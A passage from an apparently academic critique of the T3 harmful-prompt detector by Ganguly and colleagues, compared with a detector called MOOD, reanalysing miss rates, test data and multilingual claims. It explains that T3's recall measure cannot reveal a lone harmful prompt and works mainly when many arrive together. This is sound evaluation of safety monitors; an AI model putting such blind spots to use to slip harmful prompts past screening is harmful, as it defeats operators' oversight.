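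The table gives results for one version of T3. The last column is the share of harmful prompts that this version misses when it flags 5% of safe ones.

| Harmful prompts | AUROC (%) | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4 | 2.0 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 95.8 | 17.3 |
| OR-Bench (toxic prompts) | 93.4 | 25.2 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 81.0 | 58.5 |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 60.8 | 87.6 |

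Ganguly and colleagues describe the figures in the last column differently, as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the arithmetic doesn't fit that description. The OR-Bench test has 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, and another version of T3 scores 22.17% on it. That matches 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500. On another test with 46 harmful prompts, the reported 4.35% matches 2 out of 46. If the figures are the share of harmful prompts missed, T3's false alarm rate is fixed at 5%, five times the rate in MOOD, and these numbers don't support the claim that T3 reduces false positives by up to 40 times.

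The test data are also easier than MOOD's. In most tests, the safe prompts are instructions and questions from collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, while the harmful texts come from elsewhere. The harmful texts in OffensEval are tweets, so a detector that could only tell tweets from instructions would do very well on it. In MOOD, the scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets use the same kind of prompt as the safe conversations, so the difference between safe and harmful examples must lie in the reply.

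T3 did no better than chance when Ganguly and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, the source of MOOD's prompts. They treated the replies that people had preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. They blame the data, because some of the "safe" replies contain lists of profanities and the two replies to a prompt are often nearly identical. That is a fair objection, but it also means T3 depends on a clean reference sample and a clear gap between safe and harmful text.

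T3's success may also depend partly on testing many harmful prompts together. Two of its four measures compare a prompt with the other prompts in the test. One of them, recall (not the same as recall in MOOD), is the share of safe reference texts that are closer to the prompt than the prompt's k-th nearest neighbour among the n test prompts. Ganguly and colleagues prove that its expected value is k/n when the test prompts are normal.

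By the same symmetry argument, a single harmful prompt among normal ones has a recall of k/n. Even if the prompt is far from everything, its k-th neighbour is far away too, and about the usual share of reference texts lies within that distance, so recall can't reveal it. When many similar harmful prompts arrive together, they are each other's nearest neighbours, no reference text is as close, and recall falls to zero.

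On four benchmarks, the two measures that use only the reference sample missed 21% to 35% of harmful prompts, while T3 with all four measures missed 0.1% to 1.6%. An operator who sees harmful prompts one at a time should therefore expect a miss rate closer to the higher range.

Ganguly and colleagues also test harmless but unfamiliar text less than their claims suggest. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake, but T3's reference sample for that test included 3,500 of them. This made such prompts in-distribution, as Swahili would be if an operator added thousands of Swahili examples to the sample. T3 detected harmful prompts about equally well in more than a dozen languages, but the tests had no separate sets of harmless prompts in those languages. Two of T3's three embedding models are multilingual, so it might handle harmless Swahili better than MOOD's Mahalanobis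 detector, but these tests can't show whether it does.

Despite the stronger claim, Ganguly and colleagues recommend a design close to MOOD's. They suggest using T3 to screen for clear outliers and, for prompts near the boundary, a method that reasons about the user's intent.
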